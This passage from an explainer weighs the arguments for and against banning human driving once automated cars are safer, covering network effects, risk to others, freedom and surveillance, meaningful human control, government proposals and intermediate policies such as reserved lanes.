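Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to help bring about a ban on human driving. Someone injured by a driver who had declined to use a safer automated system could sue the driver for negligence and the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel.

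### Harari's network argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) that the right comparison is between all the separate human drivers and one integrated network, rather than between one human driver and one self-driving car. Two connected cars that reach a junction together would be parts of a single algorithm, so they would be less likely than two human drivers to misread each other. If the government changed a traffic rule, every car in the network could start following it at the same moment. The investor Reid Hoffman makes a similar case in *Driving in the Networked Age*, describing connected cars that act on shared information without waiting for people to interpret it.

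Harari's argument supports the view that mixing human drivers with automated cars causes problems, because a network cannot plan a human driver's movements. In the Ulm team's simulations, the computer usually found no cooperative manoeuvre when half the vehicles had human drivers. Sparrow and Howard add that people may learn to cut in front of automated cars, knowing that the cars will give way.

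Waymo's record only partly supports a ban on human driving. In most of its serious crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo, so its passengers would probably be even safer without human drivers on the road. But Waymo achieved its low injury rate on roads shared with human drivers, with almost no cooperation between vehicles. As automated cars get better at coping with human drivers, their passengers would gain less from a ban.

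Harari's comparison also has to include rare failures across the whole network. Human drivers mostly crash separately, while a shared fault can stop or endanger a whole fleet. An average crash rate can leave out the risk of such a rare disaster, so it may not show that machines are safer. Harari anticipates this objection and replies that a network can run many different algorithms at once. That would help if one company's software misread traffic cones. It would help less at a junction without signals, where all the cars need the same rules for deciding who goes first, and a fault in those rules would affect all of them.

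### How much risk justifies a ban?

Some drivers could object that the machine is safer than the average driver but not safer than they are. Sparrow and Howard take this seriously, because a small minority of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than most drivers. They answer that governments should consider the total number of lives saved, and that engineers would soon make machines as safe as the best drivers. The physician Jonathan Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), blames the slow adoption of automated cars partly on people's illusion that they are all better than average drivers. But some people do drive better than average, and a ban on human driving would apply to them too.

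Libertarians dispute the premise about risk to others. They start from John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, and they interpret harm as a violation of others' rights. One trip adds very little risk. At the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a 40-kilometre drive has about a one in 3.7 million chance of killing somebody, and that person is often the driver.

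Most people see nothing wrong with driving for fun, which adds the whole risk of driving compared with staying at home. Driving yourself to work when an automated car could have taken you adds only the difference between the two cars' risks, which is smaller. So if driving for fun is acceptable, driving yourself to work must be too.

Bhargava and Berkey accept the logic of the libertarian argument but reject its starting point, concluding that pleasure drives on public roads are often wrong already. Many readers will find that hard to believe. A better reply is that governments regulate many almost harmless acts because millions of people do them, and the small risks of individual car trips add up to tens of thousands of American deaths a year. The libertarian argument is therefore a good defence of the individual driver against blame, but a weaker one against regulation.

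Turner (2025) argues in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives* that a harmful practice becomes wrong once people have an affordable, accessible and equivalent alternative that does less harm, but that this does not by itself justify making the practice illegal.

Wilson (2025), in *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate*, objects to the choice between human and automated drivers, arguing that cities should plan for a world in which no car kills anyone, whoever drives it. Lower speed limits and better public transport would also save lives, and neither has to wait for level 5 cars. Bhargava and Berkey answer that buses and trains are often slower and less flexible, so people have more reason to refuse them than to refuse an automated car. This may be false in a dense city with good trains.

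### What a ban would take away

People who object to a driving ban on grounds of freedom can accept that machines are safer and still think a ban would take away too much freedom. The philosopher and mechanic Matthew Crawford defends the value of driving in *Why We Drive* (discussed in Mind Matters, 2020). The Human Driving Association, an American group with 10,000 members by 2019 (UnHerd, 2019), has called for a constitutional right to drive, as has the journalist Charles Cooke. According to the think tank R Street, Cooke regards driving as self-reliant freedom of movement and fears that without such a right, Americans will live under constant surveillance.

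Bhargava and Berkey reply that people could still drive on racetracks and private roads. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* (2020) similarly defends a right to drive, but only off public roads. These replies deal with the pleasure of driving and leave out independence. Someone with a car and a full tank can leave home at midnight without anyone's permission, and access to a racetrack does not replace that. Automated cars would give that independence to many people who cannot drive, such as blind people, but they would gain it whether or not human driving was banned.

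A ban on human driving could leave people dependent on a few robotaxi companies. When Waymo's passengers in Phoenix lost their freeway rides because of incidents in California, they could still drive or call a taxi with a driver. If the law had banned both, one company's decision would have kept them off the freeway. People already depend on a few companies for electricity and water, but governments usually require those companies to serve everybody and plan for failures. Governments would need to impose similar duties on robotaxi companies before a ban.

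Automated cars can add to surveillance, because a robotaxi company knows who travelled where and its cars film the street. Phones and number-plate cameras already reveal much of this, and a law could limit what companies keep. A privately owned automated car would not have to report its trips to anyone. Cooperative driving is harder to reconcile with privacy, because each car has to broadcast its position several times a second and a coordinator needs its path.

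A ban on human driving would be hardest on people who can neither afford a self-driving car nor easily use public transport. Tesla's Cybercab subscription alone would cost $3,588 a year, a large sum for somebody who drives an old car they have already paid for. Only half of the world's urban population has convenient access to public transport, according to *Calling for a more coherent policy response to driving harm*. Bhargava and Berkey concede that the cost to each person must be modest, and they suggest tax credits and government purchases of old cars. If governments paid for these, unequal access would justify delaying a ban but not rejecting it.

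### Meaningful human control

People who worry about companies and networks often fear that nobody would be answerable for what the cars do. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) worked on the same problem for autonomous weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
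- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation.

Neither condition requires a person to steer. A level 2 car with a distracted driver may fail the tracking condition, because the car cannot recognise every danger and the driver is not watching the road. A robotaxi with no manual controls could in principle meet both conditions.

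Waymo wants its cars to stop for school buses, but in Austin a remote worker's wrong answer led a car to drive on, so the system as a whole failed to track the fact that mattered. Tracing worked better, since investigators could identify the worker's answer and ask who had designed a system that relied on it. Baidu may know why its cars stopped in Wuhan, but by September 2026 it had not told the public, and tracing is of little use to passengers if only the company can do it.

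A central traffic controller would have more trouble tracking people's reasons. Suppose a computer assigns crossing slots first come, first served, and a parent is taking a seriously ill child to hospital. Other drivers might let the parent through, but the computer responds only to the order of requests, or to the size of the bids if it auctions the slots. Engineers could add an emergency button, but some passengers would press it just to save time. Thousands of passengers have conflicting reasons, so a public authority, such as a city council, would have to decide which ones count.

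Tracing responsibility would also be harder. A collision could result from the controller's plan, a car's weak brakes or a lost message, and the passengers might have no way to tell which. The controller and the cars would need matching records, and the law would have to assign responsibility for each part. Having one robotaxi company build and run everything makes it easier to hold that company responsible, but also makes passengers more dependent on it.

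Nearby human drivers complicate tracking for any automated car. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* compares three designs. A car that imitates human drivers is easier for them to predict but may copy unsafe or unlawful habits. A car that follows the law strictly can still be dangerous among people who do not expect it to do so. Leaving hard decisions to a human driver brings back the takeover problem.

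### What governments have proposed

Technologists have for years predicted a ban on human driving. In 2015 Elon Musk said that people could not go on driving a "two-ton death machine", according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015). Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo CEO* reports that Waymo's chief executive said in 2018 that the company would oppose a ban.

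Recent American proposals would restrict automated vehicles rather than human drivers. According to The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, Washington state and Massachusetts have considered banning automated vehicles without a human driver. Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026) criticises such opposition, including a New York bill that would require a human driver in for-hire vehicles.

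The Argument also polled Americans in September 2025 on whether their own city or town should allow self-driving cars. Only 28% wanted to allow them and 41% wanted to ban them, mostly because of concerns about safety and trust. Support was higher in the West, where more people have seen the cars. A government that struggles to win public support for robotaxis is unlikely to win a vote to ban human driving.

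### Between free choice and a ban

Governments could reserve some roads for automated vehicles. Suppose a motorway has three lanes, each able to carry 2,200 vehicles an hour, and 6,000 vehicles an hour want to use it. If one lane becomes automated-only, the other two can carry 4,400, so at least 27% of vehicles would have to use the reserved lane to prevent a jam in the others. At that share, the reserved lane would be little more than a third full if cooperative driving doubled its capacity. Opening the lane before enough vehicles can use it would therefore make traffic worse. Japan's planned lane for self-driving lorries avoids part of this problem by serving a particular kind of traffic.

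A district closed to human drivers would be a small trial of Harari's network. Pedestrians and cyclists would still be there, so the cars could not cross junctions as close together as they do in simulations. Residents with older cars, delivery drivers and plumbers would need exemptions or another way in. If every car stopped, passengers could walk home because the district would be small. Robophilosophy's *The Future of Autonomous Driving* instead recommends keeping private automated cars out of cities, because they would work there only if cities were redesigned.

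The Argument suggests letting people drive but being much stricter about who may. Courts sometimes let repeat drunk drivers keep their licences because they could not otherwise get to work, and officials hesitate to take licences from elderly people who are no longer safe to drive. Affordable robotaxis would remove that reason for leniency. The argument about risk to others is strongest for dangerous drivers, and stricter licensing would restrict them while leaving careful drivers alone. It would work only where robotaxis run, which at present excludes most small towns.

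A country could also keep some human drivers as a reserve in case the network failed. Driving skill fades without practice, so these drivers would have to drive regularly on real roads, and under a complete ban they would gradually lose their skills. Human drivers need longer gaps between vehicles, so they could not replace a dense automated network. They would be more useful for driving ambulances, evacuation buses and food deliveries than for ordinary commuting, and those vehicles would need to keep their steering wheels.
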